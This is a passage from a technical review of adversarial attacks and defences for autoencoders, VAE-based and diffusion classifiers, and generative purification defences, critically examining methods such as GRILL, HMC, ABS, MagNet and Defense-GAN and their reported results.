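where $J_k$ contains the derivatives of layer $k$'s outputs with respect to its inputs. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix stretches it in some directions and shrinks it in others, and the factors are called the singular values of the matrix. If the signal runs along a direction with a singular value of 0.01 in three successive layers, only a millionth of it is left. The condition number of a layer is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and a layer is ill-conditioned if this number is very high.

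Gupta and Ajanthan had found a similar problem in 2022 in quantised classifiers, which store their weights at low precision. Poor gradient flow made these networks look more robust than they were. Their remedy works on class scores, so it can't be applied to an autoencoder.

A near-zero singular value doesn't always hide an attack, though. The same singular values govern the forward and backward passes, so if a layer passes back almost no gradient along some direction, a small step in that direction also has almost no effect on the output. As long as the linear approximation holds, the attacker loses nothing by ignoring that direction. Khan and Storkey showed that the best small attack follows the direction the encoder stretches most.

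The gradient is misleading when a larger step would take the attacker out of the flat region. Suppose a layer computes $\tanh(u)$, which levels off at 1, and $u$ is currently 4. The slope there is about 0.001, so gradient ascent barely changes $u$. Yet lowering $u$ to 0 would reduce the output from 0.999 to 0. To move $u$ that far, the attacker needs a signal other than the output's gradient.

### Multiplying the distortions

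The first remedy that Ramanaik and colleagues propose is to multiply the output distortion by the latent distortion. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $\Delta$ a distance, the attacker maximises

$$\Delta\big(Y(x_a), Y(x)\big) \cdot \Delta\big(\phi(x_a), \phi(x)\big)$$

By the product rule, the gradient is the output distortion times the gradient of the latent distortion, plus the latent distortion times the gradient of the output distortion. Suppose the latent distortion is 2 with a gradient of 1, and the output distortion is 0.5, but its gradient has shrunk to 0.000001 on its way back through the decoder. An attack on the output alone gets a gradient of 0.000001. The product gives

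$$0.5 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.000001 = 0.500002$$

so the attack keeps moving.

But nearly all of this gradient comes from the latent part. When the decoder's gradient has vanished, the product loss moves the image in the same direction as an ordinary attack on the latent code, with a different step length. Ramanaik and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which largely evens out differences in the size of the gradient. For a single image, the product loss should therefore improve little on the latent attack in the situation it was designed for. Their results are consistent with this. On a β-VAE, the product loss caused 6% to 16% more distortion than the latent attack with the same distance. On a TC-VAE, their name for the β-TCVAE, it did worse than the best existing attacks.

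GRILL itself goes further and uses the distortion at every layer. Let $\phi_k(x)$ be the output of layer $k$. The loss is

$$\Delta\big(Y(x_a), Y(x)\big) \cdot \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} w_k\, \Delta\big(\phi_k(x_a), \phi_k(x)\big)$$

The gradient of layer $k$'s distortion passes back only through that layer and the ones before it. If layer 30 blocks the gradient, the terms for layers 1 to 29 are unaffected and still push the image's activations away from their usual values. This may move layer 30's input out of the region where the layer is flat. The method can't get around a blockage in the first layer, because every term's gradient passes through it.

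This is roughly the reverse of feature matching, because GRILL pushes the representations at all levels away from where they were.

In the first version, the weights $w_k$ favour well-conditioned layers. If $\kappa_k$ is the condition number of layer $k$ and $S$ the sum over all $n$ layers, then

$$w_k = \frac{S - \kappa_k}{(n-1)\,S}$$

The formula gives layers very different weights only when one or two of them account for most of $S$. If ten of fifty layers had a condition number of 1,000 and the rest had 10, each of the ten would still get about 90% of the weight of each of the others. Ramanaik and colleagues found that these weights caused more distortion than equal or random ones on NVAE, but made almost no difference on a better-conditioned model. They later described the weighting as a side issue.

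The first version also includes a lemma meant to prove that the product loss beats the output loss when the decoder is ill-conditioned, but the lemma can't be right as written. According to the lemma, the input that maximises the product loss causes at least as much output distortion as the input that maximises the output loss, and usually more. But the input that maximises the output loss causes the most output distortion by definition, so no other input can cause more. The claim makes sense only for the inputs that gradient ascent actually finds, and for those we have to look at the experiments.

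### Results without a defence

In most of the experiments, Ramanaik and colleagues looked for a universal perturbation, a single change that damages the reconstructions of all test images. The attack starts from random noise and processes the images in batches. After each Adam step, it rescales the whole perturbation so that the largest change to any pixel is exactly the attack radius $c$.

PGD instead clips each pixel separately. With rescaling, one pixel with an unusually large change shrinks the changes to all the others, so the attack may leave much of the allowed perturbation unused. A universal perturbation also can't do more damage than the best perturbation for each image, since an attacker who works image by image could always use the universal one. For both reasons, the resulting distortions are lower bounds on the worst that an attack could cause.

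Besides the β-VAE, the TC-VAE and NVAE, the tests covered a diffusion autoencoder (DiffAE), whose decoder rebuilds the image by removing noise in many small steps. The current version adds a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. Ramanaik and colleagues combined the latent, output, product and GRILL losses with different distances, twelve combinations in all. An intermediate version of the paper lists these output distortions, measured as L2 distances, for the smallest and the largest of three radii:

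| Model | Radius | Best existing attack | GRILL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.05 | 7.41 | 7.86 | 6% |
| β-VAE | 0.07 | 9.08 | 12.76 | 41% |
| TC-VAE | 0.05 | 7.56 | 7.91 | 5% |
| TC-VAE | 0.07 | 9.61 | 11.61 | 21% |
| NVAE | 0.035 | 5.67 | 18.72 | 230% |
| NVAE | 0.05 | 8.16 | 60.26 | 638% |
| DiffAE | 0.31 | 87.41 | 96.45 | 10% |
| DiffAE | 0.33 | 89.05 | 99.94 | 12% |

The increases in the last column are calculated from the two columns before it, and some differ widely from the gains printed in the paper. For NVAE, the paper reports gains of 38% at the smallest radius and 3% at the largest. It compares the best attack with the second best, and on NVAE both were forms of GRILL, so the printed gains do not show how badly the existing attacks did.

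In the current version, GRILL's distortion on NVAE is 38% to 57% above the baselines, and GRILL gains little on the β-VAE or the masked autoencoder. This advantage is much smaller than the intermediate table implies. Both versions show that GRILL helps most on NVAE, and I would rely on that finding rather than on any particular percentage.

NVAE is also the model with the worst conditioning. Ramanaik and colleagues estimated the singular values of each layer's weights and found several NVAE layers with values close to zero, although NVAE's training limits the largest ones. The β-VAE and the TC-VAE had moderately small values, while DiffAE was well-conditioned except in the last layer of its encoder. On NVAE, the latent attack's gradients were clustered around zero, while GRILL's were spread much more widely.

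This supports the diagnosis, but four or five models that differ in many other ways aren't enough to establish it. The singular values of the weights also don't account for the activation functions, which are often the reason a layer is flat.

On DiffAE, the choice of distance mattered far more than the choice between GRILL and the older loss. At a radius of 0.31, the latent attack caused a distortion of 48 with the L2 distance and 87 with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. GRILL raised the cosine similarity result to 96. Testing DiffAE only with the L2 distance would have made it look about twice as robust as it is. The radius of 0.31 is several times the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10, and Ramanaik and colleagues reduced it to 0.08 for attacks on individual images.

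They also tried the loss on two models that answer questions about images, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with radii from 0.01 to 0.03. They report that attacks on the output mostly changed the wording of the answers, while GRILL led to invented content and endless repetition. Their printed examples are less clear-cut, because plain output attacks also got Gemma 3 to describe Inca terraces and a square in Mexico when it was shown a photograph of a Bolivian salt flat.

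### The attack with HMC switched on

For the adaptive test, Ramanaik and colleagues write the defended model as $D(x) = g(Y(x))$, where $g$ is the defence, and look for

$$\max_{\|x_a - x\|_\infty \le c} \; \Delta\big(D(x_a), D(x)\big)$$

The attacker therefore tries to maximise the distortion that remains after the defence is applied. For each model, they took the strongest existing attack and the best form of GRILL from the undefended tests, and optimised both again with HMC active. The perturbations were again universal.

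GRILL outperformed the strongest baseline on four of the five models. It gained up to 102% on NVAE, 78% on the β-VAE, 35% on the TC-VAE and 15% on DiffAE. It showed no gain on the masked autoencoder.

The β-VAE result is surprising, because GRILL had gained little on that model without the defence. A plausible explanation is that HMC disrupts the gradient. The sampler sits between the encoder and the decoder, so the gradient of the output distortion must pass through a long, random chain. The gradients of GRILL's terms for the encoder's layers don't pass through that chain, so GRILL would still have a usable gradient where an attack on the output has mostly noise. If so, GRILL's loss also works against this defence, although it was designed for ill-conditioned layers.

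Both attacks in the comparison knew about the defence, so the gains measure the advantage of one loss over another, not how much the attacker gained from that knowledge. Measuring the latter would require running the perturbations GRILL finds on the undefended model against the defended one and comparing the damage with that of the adaptive version. On classifiers, the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks can be very large. Boytsov (2025) built a randomised ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

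The gains are also relative. If a defence cuts the damage from 8 to 1 and a better attack doubles it to 2, the attack has gained 100%, but the defence is still working well. Even under GRILL, HMC reduced the distortion on the β-VAE, the TC-VAE and DiffAE compared with the undefended models.

The percentages may understate GRILL's advantage over the older attack. HMC draws new random numbers on every run, so two reconstructions of the same clean image already differ. Suppose they differ by 4, the older attack gives a distortion of 5, and GRILL gives 6. GRILL's gain is then 20%, although it has added twice as much distortion (2 rather than 1). Correcting for this requires the distortion at radius zero.

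The HMC defence came closest to breaking on NVAE, where it reduced GRILL's distortion only slightly, although Kuzina and colleagues had found that it improved NVAE's reconstructions under their fixed attack. Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that the reduction was small because NVAE is poorly conditioned.

The HMC chain might also move too slowly. With the tiny steps that Kuzina and colleagues used for CelebA faces, it could correct small errors in the code but would be unlikely to recover the correct code after a stronger attack. Raising the step size would be an easy way to test this. If distortion then fell, the weakness would lie more in the settings than in the method.

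### How adaptive the attack was

Everything so far assumes that the attack went through the sampler, but the paper leaves some doubt about this. Its formula places the defence after the autoencoder's output, whereas HMC corrects the latent code before the decoder runs, so the formula can't be a literal description of what Ramanaik and colleagues ran.

They also state that they ran the attacks on NVAE and DiffAE "solely on the encoder". HMC runs after the encoder, so if they kept this restriction in the adaptive test, they computed the perturbations for these two models without accounting for the sampler. The 102% on NVAE would then show how well a stronger fixed attack does against HMC. That would still count against the defence, since a stronger fixed attack is easier to mount than an adaptive one, but it wouldn't answer the question Kuzina and colleagues left open. The β-VAE and TC-VAE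 results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence about adaptive attacks, even though the gains are smaller.

The paper doesn't give the number of HMC steps, explain how gradients pass through the sampler, or mention averaging over several chains. All three could change what the result means.

The number of steps in the chain determines how strong the defence is. An attacker has good reason to shorten the chain to save time, but if the final evaluation also used a short chain, the attack was tested against a weaker defence than the published one.

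An attacker could differentiate through every step of the HMC chain, which would give a correct but very noisy gradient. Treating HMC as the identity in the backward pass instead would make the attack similar to the ordinary attack on the encoder.

The lack of explicit averaging may matter less here than in the test by Kuzina and colleagues. A universal attack optimizes one perturbation over many images, each with its own random chain, and Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, so some of the noise should cancel out even with a single chain per image. The attack by Kuzina and colleagues had to find a separate perturbation for each image, so it could not average across images. This could be one reason why the later attack made progress and theirs did not, though the two groups also used different losses and models.

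They also measured damage differently. Kuzina and colleagues reported structural similarity and the accuracy of a classifier, while Ramanaik and colleagues reported L2 distances. An L2 distance of 10 could come from a slight change in brightness over the whole picture or from a new face in the middle of it, so we can't tell from these distances how much of the recovery HMC originally achieved has survived.

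By the standards of Tramèr and colleagues, the test attacks the whole defence, at least on the smaller models. But it doesn't include a search for the part most likely to fail, such as the chain's convergence. It also reuses the losses that worked best in the undefended test instead of comparing losses with the defence active. The adaptive results are probably some way below what a determined attacker could achieve, particularly one who attacks each image separately.

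### Models and defences outside the test

HMC is the only added defence in the adaptive test. The training penalties of the β-VAE and the TC-VAE are also defences, but they add no component to the model, so GRILL's results without an added defence apply to them directly. These results suggest that standard attack losses had missed some of the damage, especially at larger radii. GRILL acknowledges that its advantage shrinks when the attack radius is very small.

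The tests did not include the Seatbelt-VAE, the smooth encoders or the AVAE, the models that held up best under fixed attacks. They would be natural targets for GRILL, which needs no knowledge of how a model was trained. Their training methods may make the encoder less sensitive partly by flattening some of its layers. If so, GRILL should do noticeably better than PGD, because it works around flat layers. If it did no better, that would be modest evidence that the robustness is real.

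The first version of the paper also proposed a defence that inserts small filters between the layers of a trained autoencoder. It trains the filters adversarially and keeps the autoencoder's weights fixed. The filters are part of the path from input to output, so an adaptive attack would have to include them.

GRILL does not apply to autoencoders with discrete latent codes, such as the VQ-VAE. These models replace the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a fixed list of vectors. A small change to the image usually doesn't change which entry is chosen, so the gradient through this step is zero, as it is when a defence rounds pixels. Weighting the layers differently doesn't fix the zero gradient, but BPDA might. The usual training method for a VQ-VAE already copies the gradient past the lookup as if it were the identity function, and an attacker could use the same approximation.

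## Adaptive attacks on classifiers made from VAEs

Five years before GRILL, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against a classifier built on a VAE. Because the model was a classifier, they could measure success by counting wrong labels.

### How a VAE classifies an image

An ordinary classifier learns to go from an image to the probability of each label. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is within each class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

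$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}$$

If all classes are equally common, a classifier made from VAEs picks the class under which the image is most probable. Suppose the log-probability of an image is −100 under class 4 and −103 under class 9. The image is then $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable under class 4 as under class 9, so a classifier with only these two classes gives class 4 a probability of about 95%.

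A VAE can estimate $p(x \mid y)$ if it is trained on only one class or receives the class as an extra input. Computing the exact value would require integrating over every possible code, so Schott and colleagues search for the best code under each class. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) instead draws ten codes per class from the encoder and takes a weighted average.

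### The case for robustness

Real images of a class occupy a manifold, a thin region of the space of all possible images. Li and colleagues start from the conjecture that adversarial inputs lie far from this manifold. A generative classifier's score for "dog" is the log-probability of the image as a dog, so it tests whether the image is anywhere near that class, which an ordinary classifier's score doesn't do.

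The same score can also reveal an attack. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the classifier labels it a dog. Under a perfect generative model, either the picture is ambiguous or its probability given the class "dog" is unusually low. A detector can reject it in the second case. The detector and the classifier share one generative model, so the attacker can't exploit a mismatch between them.

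Schott and colleagues call their version analysis by synthesis (ABS), because it classifies an image by trying to produce it. They point out that ordinary networks often label pure noise with high confidence, because training doesn't constrain their outputs on inputs far from real images. A generative model can detect noise because it has low likelihood under every class.

Both arguments depend on the generative model being accurate, including on inputs an attacker might try. The conjecture is also disputed. Li and colleagues mention a synthetic example by Gilmer and colleagues that challenges it, and they cite early attacks on VAEs as evidence that generative models can be fragile. They do not claim that their classifiers would withstand every attack.

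### What Li and colleagues tested

They compared several versions of their classifier. The most robust, GBZ, assumes that a latent code $z$ gives rise to both the image and the label. For class $k$, it draws codes $z_1, \dots, z_N$ from an encoder that receives both the image and the class, and computes

$$\ell_k(x) = \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\big(\log p(x \mid z_i) + \log p(k \mid z_i) + \log p(z_i) - \log q(z_i \mid x, k)\big)$$

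The first term measures how well the code reconstructs the image. The second measures how well a separate label decoder recovers class $k$ from the code. The third is the code's probability under the prior, and the last corrects for the encoder giving some codes higher probability than others.

On full CIFAR-10, two of the purely generative versions classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. For this dataset, Li and colleagues therefore gave the VAE features from VGG16, an existing image classifier, instead of pixels. They also tried several detectors. The most relevant one here measures the KL divergence between the classifier's output probabilities and the average for the predicted class, and rejects the image if the divergence is large.

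Under fixed attacks, GBZ did much better than ordinary classifiers on most tests. Two black-box attacks were less effective than white-box PGD, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the gradients were sound. Yet PGD left GBZ with 31% accuracy on MNIST at radii up to 0.3, while a variant of PGD with momentum left only 5%. The large gap between two similar attacks suggests that PGD was not optimizing the loss well.

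Their appendix describes an adaptive attack. It averages over the random codes, and adds a penalty for triggering the detector. These are the results for GBZ on MNIST at a radius of 0.2, against a detector that checks the log-probability of the image and its predicted label. The last column follows from the two before it:

| Attack | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Images that fool both |
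|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14% |
| With averaging over codes | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| With averaging, detector penalty 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| With averaging, detector penalty 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| With averaging, detector penalty 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

The attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on up to 22% of the digits, although Li and colleagues concluded that an adversary cannot break the two together. It succeeded more often on a dataset of aeroplanes and frogs, at a radius of 0.1, about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10. A related model called GBY kept about 30% accuracy there and the detector caught only about 1%, so the attack fooled both on roughly two thirds of the images. Li and colleagues suspected that it had found a "hole" in the model's estimate of where real images lie.

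The two parts of the loss may also have worked against each other. As printed, both use the same label $y$. If $y$ is the true label, the detector penalty rewards making the image more probable under its true class, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. This would help explain why accuracy rose so steeply with the penalty.

### The attack of 2020

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence partly because it is complicated, with three networks, four terms in the score, heavy randomness and a detector. They noticed that the published attacks failed to reduce accuracy to zero even at a radius of 0.5 on MNIST. At that radius, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so a well-optimised attack should reduce accuracy to almost zero.

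They attacked GBZ at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Running PGD for longer and drawing more codes achieved little. They then tried random noise, which brought accuracy on MNIST below 50% after a few thousand attempts per image.

The noise was mostly irrelevant. With only ten codes per class, the scores vary so much between runs that the model misclassifies an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture until the model misclassified it. At an error rate of 5%, 50 submissions would have a 92% chance of success. Drawing more codes fixes this but makes the classifier slower.

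To find adversarial inputs that worked more reliably, Tramèr and colleagues compared each term of the score between the true class and the others. Only the label term differed much. They ran PGD on that term alone, using 100 codes instead of ten to average out the randomness (a form of EOT), and tested the images on the original model with ten codes. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. The detector, which the attack was not designed to evade, caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% of those on CIFAR-10.

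On MNIST, the momentum attack had already brought accuracy about as low. The progress there was mainly in getting past the detector.

To fool the detector more often, they first tried to minimise its KL divergence directly, but this was slow and didn't work. They then used feature matching to make the label decoder's output resemble its output for a clean image of another class. On CIFAR-10, this fooled the classifier and the detector together 99% of the time.

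After that success, they noticed a simpler attack they had overlooked. The CIFAR-10 model uses only an image's VGG features, so they matched those features directly. This fooled the classifier and the detector on every image. In their appendix, Li and colleagues had warned of a similar attack, in which someone with access to the whole system might bring an image's VGG features close to those of the wrong class.

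On MNIST, the adversarial inputs worked in 90% of runs. The 10% failure rate matches the model's error rate on clean digits, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected that randomness caused the failures. They fixed the random seed for drawing codes, which did not affect the model's accuracy, and ran PGD on the label term until the image also fooled the detector. The success rate rose to 100%. They left open whether some adversarial inputs could work almost every time without a fixed seed.

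### What carries over to a plain VAE

Kuzina and colleagues suggested in 2022 that adaptive methods might work on VAEs, but Tramèr and colleagues had already used them successfully on a model containing a VAE. They averaged over random latent codes, found the one part of the score that mattered, and matched features to get past a detector. They needed no new techniques. VAEs sample codes randomly by design, but this was only a minor obstacle.

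However, the parts that failed, including the label decoder, don't exist in a plain VAE. In GBZ, the image decoder receives the code but not the class, so it can reconstruct a 4 about equally well from the codes drawn for "4" and for "9". This is probably why the reconstruction term hardly differed between classes. The decision therefore depends on an encoder followed by a label decoder, which makes GBZ much more like an ordinary classifier than its derivation suggests. The attack on MNIST closely resembles the classifier attack that Kos and colleagues ran on latent codes in 2017, with averaging added.

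The other weak part was the VGG feature extractor. Once an altered cat image has the features of a dog, the rest of the classifier receives nearly the same input as it would for a real dog. The attack would work whatever model came after the extractor, so its 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 is almost no evidence about VAEs.

The result also doesn't refute the original argument for generative classifiers, which depends on a comparison that GBZ barely used. ABS is a better test of that argument.

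### Analysis by synthesis

ABS has no label decoder, no borrowed features and no encoder at test time. For each of the ten digits, it evaluates 8,000 random codes, starts from the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. Leaving out a constant, the score for class $c$ is

$$\ell_c^*(x) = \max_z \Big( -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z) \Big)$$

where $G_c$ is the decoder for class $c$, $\sigma$ is the assumed pixel noise and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z)$ penalises codes that are unlikely under the prior.

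These scores can't change suddenly, so Schott and colleagues derived a guarantee for the L2 norm. Leaving out the penalty term, suppose the best reconstruction of an image as a 4 is at a distance of 3, and the best one as a 9 is at a distance of 5. A change of length $r$ can increase the first distance to at most $3 + r$ and reduce the second to no less than $5 - r$. The label therefore stays the same as long as $r$ is below 1, half the difference between the two distances. With the penalty term included, the guaranteed radius averages 0.69 on MNIST, provided that the search finds the best code for each class.

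They tested ABS with a wide range of attacks and kept the best result for each image. Since they could not run the usual gradient attacks through the search for a code, they estimated gradients numerically by changing the pixels one at a time. They also tested Binary ABS, which first rounds every pixel to black or white, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The table shows accuracy under all attacks combined:

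| Norm and radius | ABS | Binary ABS | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.5 | 80% | 39% | 35% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 8% | 77% | 88% |
| L0, 12 pixels | 78% | 82% | 0% |

Plain ABS is robust in the L2 and L0 norms but not in L-infinity. Binary ABS does well in L-infinity, but so does an ordinary network with the same rounding, which keeps 64% accuracy, so much of that robustness comes from the rounding. The smallest image changes that made plain ABS misclassify a digit had a median L2 length of 2.3, and they often produced a digit that a person would also find ambiguous.

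The attack that Schott and colleagues designed for ABS finds the most probable wrong class, moves the image 1% of the way towards that class's reconstruction, and repeats this until the label changes. It then searches back towards the original image for a smaller change. Some general-purpose attacks were stronger than this adaptive attack on both plain ABS and Binary ABS. On plain ABS in the L2 norm, the adaptive attack on its own left 85% accuracy, while two general-purpose attacks left 83%. On Binary ABS, the adaptive attack left 97%, while one of the general-purpose attacks with estimated gradients left 41%.

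Schott and colleagues acknowledged that missing gradients might give ABS an unfair advantage. But an attacker doesn't need to differentiate through the search. At the best code, a tiny change in the code has no first-order effect on the score, so the gradient depends only on the direct effect of the image. For the gap between a wrong class $c$ and the true class $y$, this gives

$$\nabla_x\big(\ell_c^*(x) - \ell_y^*(x)\big) = \frac{G_c(z_c^*) - G_y(z_y^*)}{\sigma^2}$$

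where $z_c^*$ and $z_y^*$ are the best codes for the two classes. The attacker should move the image along the difference between the two reconstructions, both of which the model has already computed. If ABS reconstructs the original digit well, this is initially almost the same direction as in the custom attack, so the L2 result may not change much. The formula would also work for PGD in other norms, and it avoids the errors of numerical estimates.

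In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues set an exercise that named ABS as a target. Their attack on the label term has no counterpart for ABS, so a solution would need a different approach. The closest thing to one is probably the work Chen, Xie and Zhu published the same year on breaking defences based on deep generative models. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) reports that this work found that VAEs with larger latent codes classified MNIST less accurately and less robustly. This is relevant to ABS because a small code limits what each decoder can reproduce.

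### From digits to natural images

ABS did not scale well to CIFAR-10, where it classified only 54% of clean images correctly in a preliminary experiment. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the ten VAEs with a single diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step and receives the class as an extra input. They calculated the log-probability of an image under each class by following the process from image to noise. The classifier reached 95.04% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, about the same as an ordinary network.

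The classifier got every image wrong under PGD, both at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and at an L2 radius of 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only 216 images because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes. They had checked their gradients against numerical estimates, and with correct gradients they needed no special attack.

They suggest that ABS was robust because straight-line distance is a sensible measure of similarity for digits, but not for photographs. The diffusion model also has no small latent code, as its internal state is as large as the image. Either explanation would limit how far the MNIST results apply to VAEs for natural images. A VAE does have a small code, but its decoder often relies on the same pixel-by-pixel distance.

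### Diffusion classifiers since 2023

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, had more success with a different estimate of the probability. Their diffusion classifier adds noise $\epsilon$ to the image and asks the model to predict that noise for each class in turn. The class with the smallest average error wins. The score is

$$\ell_y(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\big[w_t\, \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\|_2^2\big]$$

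where $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $w_t$ is a weight. Apart from a constant, this is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image, like the objective of a VAE.

Their full defence, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), first takes five steps that make the image more probable under the model without reference to any class, and keeps each pixel within 8/255 of its value in the input. It then classifies the result. They report these accuracies on 512 CIFAR-10 images:

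| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| Best adversarially trained model for L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |

Chen and colleagues attacked RDC adaptively. By default, they ran AutoAttack with BPDA, treating the five preliminary steps as the identity in the backward pass. They could compute exact gradients only for a version with one preliminary step, because five would have needed too much memory. That version's accuracy was 69.53% under exact gradients and 69.92% under BPDA, so the approximation weakens the attack only slightly with one step. Whether this holds with five steps remains untested.

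Another attack adds a term that favours images to which the diffusion model already assigns high probability, since the preliminary steps should alter these less. It tries weights of 0, 1 and 10 for this term and counts an image as broken if the attack succeeds with any of them. A weight of 0 removes the term, so this attack should do at least as well as BPDA. However, it left accuracy at 77.54%, compared with 75.67% for BPDA, a difference of about ten images. The two attacks may have been optimised differently, but the gap suggests that the reported accuracy depends somewhat on the details of the attack.

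The figures for spatial distortion, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their brightness, also need checking. Accuracy for the diffusion classifier alone is the same with and without the attack, which may mean that the model is very robust or that the attack isn't working.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that an optimal diffusion classifier would be 100% robust at the usual radii. But they define "optimal" as having the lowest possible error on both the training and the test images. Such a model has effectively memorised every test image with its label and only has to recognise a slightly altered copy, so we can't infer from this result how robust a model could be on images it has never seen.

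RDC has better evidence from adaptive attacks than any VAE defence, but all of it comes from RDC's creators, and an independent test would take a lot of compute. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, reports that RDC takes several hundred times as much compute to run as that defence. Each step of an attack on RDC takes a similar amount of compute to running it.

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports that a classifier made from the image generator Stable Diffusion kept 79.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 0.05, and 81.18% at an L2 radius of 0.05. Accuracy was almost the same under both limits, although the L-infinity limit allows changes about 55 times as large in L2 norm, even for a small CIFAR-10 image. These figures are therefore poor evidence of robustness.

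*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports good robustness for classifiers trained on a diffusion model's internal features. These classifiers aren't generative, because they don't compare an image's probability under different classes. Feature matching would be an obvious attack to try on them.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), a follow-up to RDC, gives guarantees that don't depend on any particular attack. It derives a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change with the image. A tighter limit is difficult to derive, so the paper also uses randomised smoothing, which certifies a larger radius by classifying many noisy copies of the image and combining the results.

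## Adaptive attacks on generative models that clean a classifier's input

The Robust Diffusion Classifier makes an image more probable under its model before labelling it. Purification defences use only this kind of cleaning step and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. Researchers have attacked these defences adaptively since 2017, so there is much more evidence about them than about defended VAEs.

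Purification resembles the HMC defence. Both move an attacked input towards something probable under a generative model, often in many small steps with random draws. HMC moves a latent code, while most purifiers change the pixels. Either way, the attacker has to get a useful gradient from a long and noisy computation.

### MagNet and a room full of copies

Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) defends a classifier with autoencoders trained only on clean images. One kind of detector rejects an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction. Another rejects it if the classifier gives very different outputs for the image and the reconstruction. If an image passes, the classifier labels its reconstruction. Reconstructing the image is meant to remove adversarial changes that are too small for the detectors to catch.

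An L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced the undefended classifiers to 0% accuracy. The defended classifiers either rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of attacked images on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. However, these attacks targeted the classifier alone.

Meng and Chen acknowledged that the defence becomes much weaker if the attacker has its weights, so they trained eight different autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and picked one at random for each use. They switched off the detectors for this test. An attack made for the autoencoder in use reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero, while accuracy stayed above 90% under attacks made for any of the others. When the autoencoder was picked at random, accuracy was about 81%, as one would expect if the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight and fails otherwise.

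But the attacker doesn't have to guess. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a small change that worked on all of them at once:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

Here $R_j$ is the reconstruction by copy $j$, and $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives the reconstruction the attacker's chosen label. $D_j$ is a detector's score and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. The attack never used the defender's own autoencoders, but the resulting images fooled them 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 length of the change was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on an undefended classifier. Like EOT, adding up the losses over many copies removes whatever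 is peculiar to a single random draw.

They also attacked APE-GAN, which cleans images with a generative adversarial network. Including the cleaning network in the loss was enough for a 100% success rate. The adversarial inputs were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the cleaned versions were 5.8 away, so the cleaning network had made the change larger. It also made faint lines in the attacked digits more visible.

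### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend searches for the most probable image within a small radius of the input, according to a generative model called PixelCNN. Song and colleagues claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 0.031. They dismissed an attack through the whole defence because the gradients vanish and it takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in for PixelDefend, and accuracy fell to 9%. The identity is a reasonable choice because PixelDefend can't move the image far. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

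Defense-GAN replaces the image with the closest one that its generator $G$ can produce. It finds the code $z$ for this image by gradient descent from several random starts, and the classifier labels $G(z)$. Samangouei and colleagues attacked it by differentiating through the whole descent. Even with no limit on the size of the change to the image, this fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%. Athalye and colleagues point out that such a low success rate suggests the attack's gradients were broken.

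They first considered an ideal version of the defence, which always finds the image $G$ can produce that is closest to the input. This version would leave any image that $G$ can produce unchanged, so they searched over codes $z$ for an image $G(z)$ that was close to the original digit but misclassified. The search succeeded every time on MNIST, with a change about 1.5 times as large as the one needed to fool an undefended classifier.

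But the same images failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect and often returned a slightly different image, which the classifier classified correctly. A second attack applied BPDA to the actual search and reduced accuracy to 55%. Some of the defence's remaining robustness therefore comes from errors in its search.

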